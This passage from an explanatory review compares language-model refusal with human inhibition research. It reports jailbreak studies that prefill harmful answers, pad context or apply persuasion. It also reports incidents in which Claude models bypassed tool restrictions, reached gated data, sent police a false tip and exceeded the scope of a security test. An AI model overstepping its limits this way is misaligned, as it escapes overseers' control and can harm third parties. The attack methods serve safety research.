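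Gamage attributes the broken rules to diluted attention, but if that were the only cause, the neutral text should have led to as many violations as the cloud tools did. Perhaps the models treated the cloud tools as relevant to the fault, so the descriptions competed more strongly with the rules. Gamage also argues that models become less likely to obey prohibitions as a conversation grows, but keep following requirements. The evidence for this comes mainly from one prohibition, against bullet points, and some models often ignored one of the requirements from the start.

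A model's own earlier output can also compete with a rule, as when a reply with bullet points sets an example for the next one. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) found that after an agent correctly decided one case, it became more likely to break policy on a similar case in the same session.

There is little direct evidence that reminders restore refusal. Gamage recommends repeating the rules every few turns and says this restores compliance, but in all three of the study's conditions the models received the rules only once, near the start. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of position by placing the same instruction about when to refuse either before or after a question about an image. But its questions are harmless, so it cannot show whether a late reminder helps a model refuse harmful requests.

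The guard model results tentatively suggest that prominence matters more in long contexts. The models detected harmful text better when copies of it filled the input than when harmless text surrounded a single copy. The difference was 9.4 points in the shortest inputs and 42.4 points in the longest. But the copies replaced all the harmless text, so the result doesn't show what effect a reminder would have if that text were still there.

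### When a task prevails over a restriction

Similar conflicts arise outside benchmarks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude models worked around restrictions. Some used link-shortening services to get around limits in a tool for fetching web pages. Others reached data that was supposed to require an access token or a fee. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

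In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

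The task may have crowded out the restriction in this case. But the model may also have judged that a tip form was allowed, or failed to see that a false tip could do harm. Similarly, a model that gets around a limit in its tools may take the limit for a technical fault rather than a rule. Or it may understand the rule, but training may have made finishing the task the stronger response. Any of these causes could lead to the same sequence of actions.

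Chance makes a single case even harder to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope of a security test in 9 of 43 runs. Someone who saw only one run could easily misjudge how the model usually behaves. To find the cause, researchers would have to repeat the task many times while changing one thing, such as how prominent the restriction was, because even a reliable failure rate would not explain why the model failed.

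### A reversal test for models

No published study appears to have varied both how narrow a model's attention is and whether the most salient cue favours complying or refusing. A study could adapt the design of the gambling experiments, which changed only whether the prize or the odds were in large print. Every prompt would contain the same harmful request, a reason to comply and a reminder of the harm. Either the reason or the reminder would come just before the model's reply, and the other would come at the start. To narrow the model's attention, the researchers would put a long stretch of neutral text between the two.

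A calculation with invented numbers shows what different explanations predict. Suppose the reminder adds 5 to the score for refusing, the reason to comply adds 4 to the score for complying, and neither response has any other advantage. With a short text, both cues count in full, so refusing scores 1 higher and its probability is e^1 / (e^1 + 1), or 73%.

Now suppose that long text reduces the influence of whichever cue is farther from the reply to 0.3 of its normal value. If the reason to comply is near the reply, refusing has a lead of 0.3 × 5 − 4 = −2.5, so the probability of refusal is 8%. If the reminder is near the reply, the lead is 5 − 0.3 × 4 = 3.8, and the probability is 98%. The table compares this case with one in which long text weakens only the reminder, wherever it is, and one in which it weakens both cues equally.

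| Effect of long text | Short text | Long text, reason to comply nearest | Long text, reminder nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakens the distant cue (myopia) | 73% | 8% | 98% |
| Weakens only the reminder | 73% | 8% | 8% |
| Weakens both cues equally | 73% | 57% | 57% |

Only myopia predicts that, with the reminder nearest, a model will refuse more often with the long text than with the short one.

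Existing studies suggest several precautions. Urging made base models refuse more often, so researchers should first test each cue alone, in a short text, to confirm whether it makes the model refuse more or less often. Both cues should come from the user, because agents obeyed rules from the user more readily than the same rules in a document. The requests should be ones the model refuses only some of the time, since a reminder can't raise a refusal rate that is already 100%.

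The researchers would also have to check that the long text narrowed the model's attention. Attention weights alone can't establish this, and a better measure is how much the probability of refusal changes when a neutral sentence replaces one of the cues. If the long text narrows attention, replacing the distant cue should affect refusal less than it did in the short text, while replacing the nearby cue should affect it about as much as before. Another version could replace the neutral text with a demanding second task, which would be closer to the experiments on dieters and smokers.

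Testing harmless near-copies of the requests would show whether the reminder made the model more sensitive to harm or just more inclined to refuse everything. Measuring the harmfulness direction in each condition would help show whether the cues changed how harmful the request seemed or only how the model responded to it. If refusal reversed while this measurement stayed the same, the model would resemble the drinkers at the slot machine. Even that result would not show suppression, because the reminder might only have strengthened the tendency to refuse.

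## Can a model stop once it has begun to comply?

If refusal is inhibition, a model should be less likely to stop after starting a harmful answer than to refuse at the outset. In people, holding back an action and stopping one already under way are different abilities, which *Assessing Impulsivity in Humans and Rodents* calls action restraint and action cancellation. Psychologists measure restraint with the go/no-go task and cancellation with the stop-signal task.

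### A race between going and stopping

*A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) recommends a version of the stop-signal task in which participants see an arrow and press the matching left or right key as fast as they can. On a quarter of the trials, a stop signal, such as a cross in place of the arrow, appears after a short delay. Participants must then try to hold back a press they have already begun to prepare.

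The standard explanation is a race model that the psychologists Logan and Cowan proposed in 1984. The arrow starts a go process and the signal starts a stop process, and the person holds back if the stop process finishes first. Suppose the go process takes 500 milliseconds and the stop process takes 200. If the signal appears 250 milliseconds after the arrow, the stop process finishes at 450 and the person doesn't press the key. If it appears at 350 milliseconds, the stop process would finish at 550, after the person has already pressed it.

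Experimenters can't time a successful stop directly because there is no response to measure. Instead, they adjust the delay between the go signal and the stop signal, often by 50 milliseconds at a time, until the person stops on about half of the stop signals. The go and stop processes must then be finishing at about the same time. If this happens at a delay of 300 milliseconds in someone who usually responds after 500 milliseconds, the stop process takes roughly 200 milliseconds.

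In the model, only fast responses finish before the stop process does, so presses that people fail to stop should be quicker than ordinary ones. *Design issues and solutions for stop-signal data* found this pattern on average across 8,464 participants in a study of adolescent development. Failed stops took 456 milliseconds, compared with 543 for ordinary responses, but in 6.2% of participants the failed stops were slower.

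Those exceptions matter because the race model assumes that the go process runs the same way whether or not a signal appears. Researchers disagree about how often this assumption fails. *Towards Dependent Race Models for the Stop-Signal Paradigm* notes that one recent study found no violations, and that the result may depend on how complex the stopping task is. When people must stop for one signal and ignore another, deciding whether to stop may use capacity that the response also needs. *Evidence for capacity sharing when stopping* also argues that the go and stop processes share capacity.

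A stop can also fail because the stop process never starts, which Verbruggen and colleagues call a trigger failure. This apparently happens when people press the key even though the stop signal appeared at the same moment as the arrow, early enough for the stop process to win the race. If a model continues a harmful answer, its stop process could likewise have started too late or never started.

### Tokens in place of time

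A language model computes nothing between one token and the next, so the passage of time can't favor either compliance or refusal. Instead, the text already written grows as the reply continues. A person can't take back a key press, but a model gets a new chance to stop at every token, so it can still write a refusal halfway through a harmful answer.

These repeated chances add up. If each token has a probability h of starting a refusal, the probability of refusing somewhere in the next n tokens is:

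P(refuse) = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

If h, the chance that a model starts to refuse at any given token, were only 1%, the model would refuse within 50 tokens 39% of the time. Even a weak tendency to stop should therefore show up in a long reply.

To test whether a model can stop after it has begun to comply, researchers write the beginning of a harmful answer into the model's reply and let it continue. This lets them control exactly how much of the answer already exists. Unlike a participant in the stop-signal task, the model didn't start the response itself.

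### Refusal in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how far into a reply safety training had changed two chat models, Llama 2 and Gemma. They took harmful requests with harmful answers already written, and worked through each answer one token at a time. At each position, they compared the chat model's probabilities for the next token with those of its base model, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

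D = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the probability the chat model assigns to a token, q is the probability the base model assigns to it, and Σ sums over all possible tokens. The divergence is zero if the two models assign the same probability to every token.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that refuses and one that complies. At the start of the reply, the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and the base model gives them 0.10 and 0.90. The divergence is 0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.10) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.90), or about 2. Later in the harmful answer, the chat model gives them 0.12 and 0.88, while the base model's probabilities are unchanged. The divergence is then about 0.002, so training has made almost no difference at that point.

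In both models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Some decline is expected, since grammar makes the middle of a sentence easier to predict than its beginning, but the models' behaviour changed in the same way. Llama 2 normally gave harmful answers to none of 330 harmful requests. After five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42% of the time, and after 40 tokens, 57%. Most of the increase in harmful answers came in the first five tokens, which looks more like a check that happens mainly at the start than a race that gets gradually harder to win.

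Starting a reply with a refusal had just as strong an effect in the other direction. The Llama 2 base model, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When Qi and colleagues started its replies with a short refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. Safety training could therefore achieve most of its effect just by making such phrases likely.

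Qi and colleagues explain why ordinary training would mainly affect how a reply opens. People who write example replies hardly ever begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises it for continuing one. In the extreme case, training could cut the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0 and leave the probability of the rest, given that token, at 1. The whole answer would then have a probability of 0 × 1 = 0, but the model would still complete it if something else supplied the first token.

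This fits the prediction that a refusing model has a competent harmful answer in reserve, though not necessarily one that it was holding back.

Models can also learn to stop partway through a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 further on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. Half the time, they put the refusal after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The rate of harmful continuations after five such tokens fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and after 40 tokens from 57.0% to 4.5%. On ordinary requests, a judge preferred the model's replies to those of a reference model 49.5% of the time, down slightly from 51.8%. The original model's failure to stop thus seems to reflect its training rather than a limit on what such a model can do.

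### Starting the turn again

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested models with much longer beginnings of harmful answers, up to 2,500 tokens. Refusal rates collapsed in nearly every model. Claude Sonnet 4 refused fewer than 25% of one set of harmful requests after 100 tokens of a harmful answer. With longer beginnings, its refusal rate fell towards 0–15% across four sets of requests.

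Zhang and colleagues then found that they could often restore refusal by inserting the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer. Chat software adds these tokens before each reply, and in training, refusals almost always come straight after them. The team had no access to Claude Sonnet 4's internals, so they approximated the effect by adding another assistant turn. The model's refusal rate returned to at least 90% at every length tested.

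They also trained a probe to tell harmful replies from harmless ones using the activation at one of the inserted tokens. If the probe detected harm, the software stopped the reply. The table shows results for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model after 500 tokens of a harmful answer, averaged over the four sets of requests.

| Method | Harmful replies refused or stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Training on late refusals, as in Qi and colleagues | 56% |
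| Start-of-turn tokens inserted | 87% |
| Probe at an inserted token | 99.9% |

Zhang and colleagues looked for a refusal in the next 50 tokens, so the 0.4% rate in the first row means that each token had roughly a 1 in 12,000 chance of starting one, if the chance was the same throughout. They searched for typical refusal phrases and would have missed a model that changed the subject without using one. Even so, such a small chance suggests that the harmful answer had no serious competitor in the race.

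The probe shows that the models had the information needed to judge harm correctly but were not using it to refuse. Across several model families, the probe classified unfamiliar replies with more than 99.5% accuracy. It rarely stopped harmless replies, flagging 0.4% of those to a set of safe questions designed to sound dangerous.

It is less clear where the judgement forms. Probes that read the latest token of the reply did worse than those that read an inserted token, so the model may put the evidence together only when a new turn seems to begin. Zhang and colleagues examined one harmful reply in a Gemma model and found that features linked to refusal were almost inactive throughout the reply, then became active at the inserted tokens. This is a single example, but it looks like a trigger failure, in which the evidence of harm was present but the stop process had not started.

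Inserting the tokens starts a stop process, but it also ends the unfinished sentence, which reduces the pressure to continue. Both effects could contribute to the return of refusal.

Writing style alone is unlikely to explain the probe's accuracy. Style was a concern because the harmful replies used to train the probe, and the long beginnings in the main test, came from a GPT model that the team had deliberately made compliant. But the probe also worked when the tested models wrote their own harmful replies to adversarial requests. In Gemma, it reduced the average success rate of four such attacks from 76.5% to 2.0%.

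In some models, detecting harm and starting a new turn were still not enough to reliably produce a refusal. The same four attacks succeeded 98% of the time against a small Mistral model. Inserting the start-of-turn tokens lowered this to 60%, and using the probe lowered it to 2%. The activations at those tokens distinguished harmful replies almost perfectly, yet the model usually did not refuse. Zhao and colleagues found the same separation between the harmfulness direction and refusal, but here it appears in the middle of a reply.

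### Waiting for the end of a sentence

A 2025 study in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of research papers, examined what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it began a harmful answer on its own and then stopped. The researchers replaced parts of the model with substitutes built from more interpretable features and traced how those features contributed to each token.

The request disguised its subject, a weapon. The model started to answer before it had connected the weapon with the user's request for instructions. Two features related to harmful requests were then active at only about 30% and 10% of their levels for a direct request. When the researchers artificially activated a feature for making the weapon, the model could refuse immediately. Activating features for the weapon in general raised the chance of a refusal to no more than 6%. The model therefore failed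 to stop at first because it had not recognized the request as harmful.

The nature of the request became clear once the model had written an opening phrase that restated the task. The features for making the weapon then reached about 80% of their level for a direct request. The tendency to refuse now competed with the tendency to finish the explanation. At first, the next token had about a 5% chance of starting a refusal. One word further into the explanation, about 30% of continuations still avoided giving details. After the next word, which began a list, the model was very likely to finish the sentence or clause, and it refused only after doing so.

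Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) attributes this delay to features that promote correct grammar and consistency, which push a model to finish a sentence even after it has detected a reason to refuse. That pressure eases when the sentence ends. The circuit study also found features for the start of a new sentence, which combined with the harmful-request features to produce the word "However".

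The researchers switched off the new-sentence features to test their role. When they held the model's attention patterns fixed, it still mostly refused, but without saying "However". When they let attention change too, the model kept complying. So the start of a sentence helps bring about the refusal, through some effect on attention that the method can't trace.

A model that has begun to refuse also tends to continue. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), which the company presents as preliminary work, examined a second disguised request that the model refused from the start. The model also refused a harmless version that asked how to detect the weapon, and wrongly described it as a request about creating weapons. Because it had begun to refuse, it had to name something objectionable as the thing it was refusing. When the researchers suppressed the features for refusing, the model described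 the harmless request correctly. The researchers could not establish why the refusal began, because much of the activity behind it was in parts of the model their method couldn't interpret.

The difficulty of stopping is therefore weaker evidence for inhibition. If it came from a strong tendency to comply, models should abandon refusals more easily than harmful answers. The Haiku example and the base models that kept refusing after a refusal phrase suggest instead that models tend to continue a reply they have begun, for reasons unrelated to safety.

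### Training a model to stop later

Two training methods from 2026 are meant to extend safety training beyond the opening of a reply. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used direct preference optimisation but presented the pairs of better and worse replies in order of difficulty. A pair counted as easy if the model's own reply before this training was closer to the safe reply than to the unsafe one. Training had three stages, and within each the range of pairs gradually widened. In each new stage, progress was measured from where the previous one had finished.

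To see how deep the effect went, Kumar and colleagues calculated how much less likely each token of an unsafe reply had become:

δ = ln(probability before training) − ln(probability after training)

Between tokens 20 and 100, the average was 3.3 with ordinary training and 9.0 with the curriculum. A typical unsafe token therefore became about 27 times less likely (e^3.3) with ordinary training and about 8,100 times less likely (e^9.0) with the curriculum. Kumar and colleagues call this suppression, but the measure captures what changed during training, not what happens while the model replies.

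The deeper effect did make it easier for models to stop a harmful reply once it had begun. When the researchers supplied the start of a harmful answer to a Qwen model, attacks succeeded 60.0% of the time after ordinary training and 23.5% after the curriculum, the largest improvement among the three models. The smallest was in a Llama model, where the rate fell from 41.6% to 29.1%. The models hardly ever refused harmless requests, and their scores on two tests of general ability stayed within about three percentage points of those after ordinary training. However, these models' safety training had been deliberately removed before the experiment. In the standard versions, which already refused most harmful requests, the curriculum kept safety about the same or improved it slightly.

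*HARC* measured harmfulness and refusal signals before and during a reply. Successful attacks weakened one or both signals before the first token. In two of the three kinds of attack, both signals then grew strong while the model was writing its harmful answer. The paper concludes that the refusal signal "comes too late" to change the reply. In the race model, that would be a slow stop process rather than a trigger failure. But the paper measured each kind of attack at the token where the signal peaked, so a brief rise could look the same as a lasting one.

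The *HARC* method trains a model so that both signals become strong together at the end of a harmful request and over the first 32 tokens of the reply, but stay weak when the request is harmless. The training also teaches explicit refusals and keeps ordinary replies close to the original model's. The average success rate of four attacks fell from 43.0% to 9.2% in a Llama model and from 63.2% to 13.3% in a Qwen model, while average scores on tests of general ability barely changed.

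Over-refusal mostly fell as well. On one set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the refusal rate dropped from 10.9% to 3.5% in Llama and from 9.1% to 2.6% in Qwen. On a second set, however, Llama's rate rose slightly, from 7.4% to 8.1%. Another method in the same comparison had a lower attack success rate than *HARC* in both models, but with that method Llama refused 88% of the first set and Qwen refused all of it.

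*HARC* did little against the attack with the best-disguised requests. That attack still succeeded 29% of the time in Llama and 34% in Qwen. Its requests produced hardly any harmfulness signal for the training to connect to refusal. Anyone able to retrain the model could also undo the protection with about 160 harmful examples.

These results don't establish that *HARC* teaches a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. None of the four attacks supplied the start of such an answer, so the training may mostly have kept the model from starting one. Versions that trained the connection only at the end of the request, or only during the reply, reduced the average attack success rate by similar amounts. Training it at both positions mainly reduced over-refusal.

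### Where the race model fits

The race model describes some of this behaviour well. Stopping a harmful answer is harder for language models than refusing at the outset, and the difference between a stop process that starts late and one that never starts helps to explain why. Claude 3.5 Haiku detected the harm late, while Gemma seems to have continued for hundreds of tokens without the stop process starting. Training can make late stops more likely, as we would expect if training made the stop process easier to trigger.

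The assumption that going and stopping are independent fits much less well. Every token a model writes can strengthen the tendency to continue and also add evidence that the reply is harmful. In Haiku, the opening words of the answer allowed the model to recognise the request, which helped to start the stop process, but they also made it harder for that process to win.

A model has to write something to stop complying, so the stop process is also a response that competes with continued compliance. A refusal fits more naturally at the start of a sentence than in the middle, so how well it competes depends on where the model is in a sentence as well as on how early the stop process began.

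A closer equivalent of the stop-signal task would vary when the evidence of harm arrives. The studies that supplied part of an answer made the harmful text longer, which increased both the model's tendency to continue and the evidence that the reply was harmful. Researchers could instead let a model begin an apparently harmless task and reveal a harmful purpose after 20, 100 or 500 tokens, sometimes at the end of a sentence and sometimes in the middle. If stopping is a race, the model should stop less often the later the purpose appears. If coherence is the main obstacle to stopping, the model should stop about as often after 500 tokens as after 20, as long as a sentence has just ended.

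## Does refusing wear out, as willpower was said to?

Many people feel that self-restraint weakens with use, so that someone who has turned down sweets all day is more likely to take one at night. If a model inhibits an answer each time it refuses, a long run of harmful requests might likewise weaken its later refusals. In 1998 the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues developed the everyday belief into the theory of ego depletion. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, summarise the theory as the claim that self-control operates like a limited resource, so that using it on one task leaves less for the next. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* uses the common comparison to a muscle that gets tired.

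### Radishes and unsolvable puzzles

In the best-known of the 1998 experiments, students who had skipped a meal sat in a room that smelled of freshly baked chocolate cookies, with cookies and a bowl of radishes in front of them. The researchers asked some students to eat only radishes and others to eat cookies, then left them alone for about five minutes. A third group saw no food. Everyone then worked on unsolvable puzzles that involved tracing a geometric figure without lifting the pencil or retracing a line. The radish group gave up after about 8 minutes, the cookie group after about 19, and the group without food after about 21.

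Baumeister's team concluded that resisting the cookies had used up something the students needed for the puzzles. But only 67 students took part, and those who got radishes may have stopped sooner because they were annoyed or felt they had already done enough for the experimenters.

Hundreds of later experiments used the same two-task method. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, describe a typical version. One group names the ink colour of words that name a different colour, as in the Stroop task, while the other group gets words that match their ink. Both groups then do a different task that requires self-control. If self-control draws on a limited supply, the first group should do worse on the second task.

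Psychologists usually express the difference between the groups as Cohen's d:

d = (mean of the rested group − mean of the depleted group) / standard deviation

Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, report that their 2010 meta-analysis of published studies found a d of 0.62, meaning that the depleted group scored 0.62 standard deviations worse than the rested group. The standard deviation measures how much people within a group differ from one another. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the depleted group did worse than about 73% of the rested group. The meta-analysis covered 198 tests from 83 studies, according to *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task*, and its margin of error was narrow, from 0.57 to 0.67.

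### How the effect shrank

A meta-analysis can be precise and still be wrong if journals mostly publish successful experiments. With 30 people in each group, a difference is statistically significant at the usual threshold only if the observed d is at least about 0.52. If researchers published only the significant results that favoured the theory, the average published effect in studies of that size would be above 0.5 even if the true effect was zero.

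Evan Carter and Michael McCullough looked for this bias in the 2010 data. One of their methods compares each study's effect with its margin of error, then extends the trend to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. *Cognitive Reserve?* reports that with this correction, the effect disappeared and even reversed slightly. Carter and other colleagues then ran a new meta-analysis that included unpublished studies and left out studies with unusual tasks. They found a reliable effect on standardised test scores but none on any other kind of second task.

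Statistical corrections can't recover unpublished experiments, and defenders of the theory criticised the correction methods. New experiments with a fixed plan were a better way to settle the question. In 2016, 23 laboratories followed the same protocol with 2,141 people and found an effect size (d) of 0.04, close to zero.

Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs objected that the replication had not used methods typical of depletion research. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, explains that the first task left out the step that builds a habit. In the original version, people cross out every letter "e" on a page until this becomes a habit. They then get a more complicated rule to leave some of the e's alone, so they have to override the habit. The 2016 version used the complicated rule from the start.

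This objection is reasonable because, with no habit to override, the 2016 task may have been difficult but required little self-control. The replication was therefore weaker evidence against ego depletion than its size suggests, but the theory still needed a test that its supporters would accept.

Vohs helped to organise one. Experts on depletion proposed the tasks, and 36 laboratories chose between two versions and tested 3,531 people. In one version, everyone crossed out every "e" for seven minutes. Half then switched to the complicated rule for eight minutes while the rest continued as before. Everyone then tried to trace figures, most of which were impossible to trace. In the other version, people wrote about a recent trip for five minutes, and half of them had to avoid every word containing an "a" or an "n". Everyone then answered questions that call for a careful estimate, such as how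 many seeds a watermelon has.

The first tasks did require effort. People in the depletion groups rated their first task 4.5 on a 7-point scale for effort and difficulty, compared with 2.6 in the other groups. But the effect on the second task was only 0.06, a difference that could be due to chance. Vohs and colleagues also found that the data were 4.4 times more likely if the effect was zero than if it was around 0.30, roughly halfway between the 2010 and 2016 results.

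Part of the result did favour depletion. On the tracing puzzles, people who had overridden a habit gave up about 27 seconds sooner than the others, though both groups kept going for more than 16 minutes on average. A similar task in the radish experiment had produced a difference of more than ten minutes.

*A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021) reports another test, led by Dang, with a different pair of tasks. People first did the Stroop task, then the antisaccade task, in which they must look away from something that suddenly appears. Both require people to override a strong tendency. Across 12 laboratories and 1,775 people, the effect was statistically significant, with a d of 0.10, which rose to 0.16 when the researchers excluded people who might have answered at random. An earlier experiment with the same tasks had found a medium-sized effect.

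These results do not rule out a small effect, but most of the older studies were far too small to detect one. An experiment needs about 41 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.62, about 1,570 for a d of 0.10, and about 4,360 for a d of 0.06.

### What defenders say now

Englert and Bertrams deny that the 36-laboratory test settled the matter, and in their title they call it evidence neither for nor against depletion. The test had some weaknesses, including exclusion rules that removed 30% of the participants. When Vohs and colleagues included everyone, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant. The effect was also larger among people who said the first task had tired them. But both findings came from exploratory analyses, which are more likely than planned ones to pick up chance patterns.

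Baumeister still defends a revised form of the theory. In a 2024 review, he and several co-authors argued that people start to conserve energy well before it runs out, and that experiments do find the effect when the first task is long and tiring enough. This could explain why tasks of 5 to 15 minutes had so little effect. It also makes the theory harder to test, since a failed experiment might always have needed a longer first task. Supporters would have to specify in advance how long the task must be. *Cognitive Reserve?*, also from 2024, concludes that the weak evidence for depletion undermines the theory behind it.

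Tired people do make mistakes. The disputed claim is that a short period of self-control uses up a general supply of willpower, leaving people less able to control themselves in an unrelated task.

### Why a model has no supply to run out

Inhibition does not depend on a limited supply of willpower, so the failed replications do not count against it. If a model refused just as firmly after many refusals as before them, it would match what most people did in the large replications. If its refusals did weaken, calling the model tired would not explain why, because the theory that self-control tires with use has held up poorly even in people.

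There is also a more basic reason to doubt that a model could be depleted. People who resist cookies are in a slightly different physical state afterwards. A chat model's weights stay the same throughout a conversation, so they contain no record of how often it has refused. Only the text changes:

probabilities for the next token = f(weights, text so far)

Suppose a model refuses ten requests in a row, and someone then copies the entire conversation into a fresh copy of the model, which has refused nothing. Both copies have the same weights and the same text, so they will give the same probabilities for the next reply, apart from tiny rounding differences. If refusing had used up a resource, the first copy would be less able to refuse than the second.

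A longer text requires more computation for each new token, but the computer carries out all of it, and this depletes nothing needed for the next reply. Some chat products save notes about earlier conversations, which affect the model only when the software adds them to the text.

Refusals can still weaken as a conversation goes on, but the cause has to be in the text, including its length. Some researchers nevertheless describe models as becoming fatigued. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) defines fatigue as a gradual loss of coherence, calibration and reliability while a model writes a long output. The paper describes models that attend less to their instructions, drift from their initial internal state and become repetitive and overconfident. These may be useful warning signs, but none of them requires a resource that runs out.

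### Fifty-one replies under pressure

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested whether models stay safe when a user keeps pursuing the same harmful goal. They used three open-weight models and two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for information about building weapons. A second copy of each model played the persistent user. An automatic classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

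The study measures conversation length by depth, the number of messages from both sides after the opening request. Depth 11 is the model's 6th reply, and depth 101 is its 51st. For the shorter conversations, the researchers generated two versions of every message and followed all the resulting branches. For the longer ones, they followed 2,500 separate conversations for each model and request. The table shows the percentage of safe replies.

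| Model | Request | 1st reply | 6th reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

This pattern can arise even if refusal doesn't weaken with use, as willpower was said to. Suppose a model has a fixed 5% chance of giving in at each reply, and never returns to safe replies once it does. Only about 8% of conversations would still be safe after 50 replies, even though the chance of giving in for the first time is the same at the fiftieth reply as at the first.

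The results for Llama on the medical request suggest that the risk of giving in may even have fallen. Safe replies dropped from 100% to 43% over the first five steps, then to 22% over the next 45. If no conversation ever recovered, the risk at each step was about 15.5% in the first stretch and only about 1.5% in the second. In a tiring model, the risk should rise. However, some conversations may have recovered, in which case these figures understate how often the model gave in. The study reports only the share of safe replies at each depth, not how often a model gave in for the first time.

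When persuasion works in shorter conversations, it also seems to work early. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (2026), one model pressed another for essays against the scientific consensus. The share of conversations that had produced such an essay rose from 6% after one turn to 26% after three, and the next two turns added about two percentage points.

Several things changed together in the long conversations. Unlike in a depletion experiment, the user kept applying pressure between refusals. Any unsafe reply also stayed in the text, where it could serve as an example for later replies. The decline continued even as the classifier rated more of the user's messages as safe, which Salmani and Lewis take as a sign that conversation history matters. But a message can look harmless on its own and still ask for the next part of a harmful answer.

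The study also relied on a single classifier, with no human check, and tested only two requests. Salmani and Lewis accept that they have not shown that length alone causes the decline.

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing length alone in *When Refusals Fail*. They gave AI agents harmful tasks and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding, with no user repeatedly pressing the request. When the padding was random tokens placed after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 40% or less, and GPT-5's stayed high. Length can therefore raise or lower refusal rates, perhaps partly by diluting attention, whereas depletion should only lower them. Some of GPT-4.1-nano's added refusals may have had little to do with safety, because it also became much worse at harmless tasks.

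### Waiting for a second marshmallow

In the Stanford marshmallow experiments, young children could eat one treat immediately or wait for a larger reward. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung adapted this test to language models in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026). At each of 20 steps, an agent had to write that it would either wait or eat its marshmallow. Eating ended the run with one marshmallow, and waiting to the end earned two. They ran the test 84,540 times with models from eight families, varying whether agents could see what others did, whether they had to question themselves before deciding, and what character they played, such as a child or someone who craved marshmallows.

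Agents ate the marshmallow at the first step in 6.2% of runs, and at one of the other 19 steps in a further 11.4%, an average of 0.6% per later step. If restraint used up a supply, the risk of giving in should have grown with every step instead of being highest at the start. Without the assigned characters, the early peak flattened and nearly all the agents waited to the end, so much of the early risk came from playing a role.

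The risk stayed low throughout for Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, and peaked at the start for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-OSS-20B. For Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small, it peaked early and rose again in the last few steps. Only this late rise resembles depletion. It is also hard to explain as a sensible calculation, because an agent that has waited 17 steps has to wait only a few more to double its reward.

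The explanations agents wrote just before eating the marshmallow changed over time. Bogdanov and colleagues used another model to sort 13,780 of them into categories, and checked a sample by hand. Early on, 42.6% of the explanations mentioned impulse or craving, but this fell to 16.0% in the last six steps. Fatigue, boredom or accumulated effort accounted for 10.6% of explanations overall and 19.7% in those steps.

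Bogdanov and colleagues argue that the change most likely occurred because models have learned how people talk about self-control and reproduce it in similar situations, not because the agents were running out of anything. The task could also encourage such talk, since an agent has no long wait to blame at the first step. They leave open how much each explanation contributes.

Part of the increase in mentions of fatigue could also come from differences between models. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small stopped refusing late more often than most models, and their explanations were also more likely to mention fatigue. Mentions of fatigue could therefore become more common near the end even if no model's explanations changed over time.

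These models are old, and waiting for a pretend marshmallow is not the same as refusing a harmful request. But the study shows that a model can describe itself as worn out even though repeated restraint has used nothing up. If a model wrote that it was tired of refusing, that would be equally poor evidence of depletion.

### Refusing one request, then facing another

To test depletion properly, researchers would have a model refuse some requests and then give it a new one on another topic. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, came close while studying whether models, like people, are more likely to agree to a small request after refusing a larger version of it. Jordan had nine models refuse a large request before they received a small one. In a control condition, the large request was about something else, which makes that condition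 similar to a depletion experiment.

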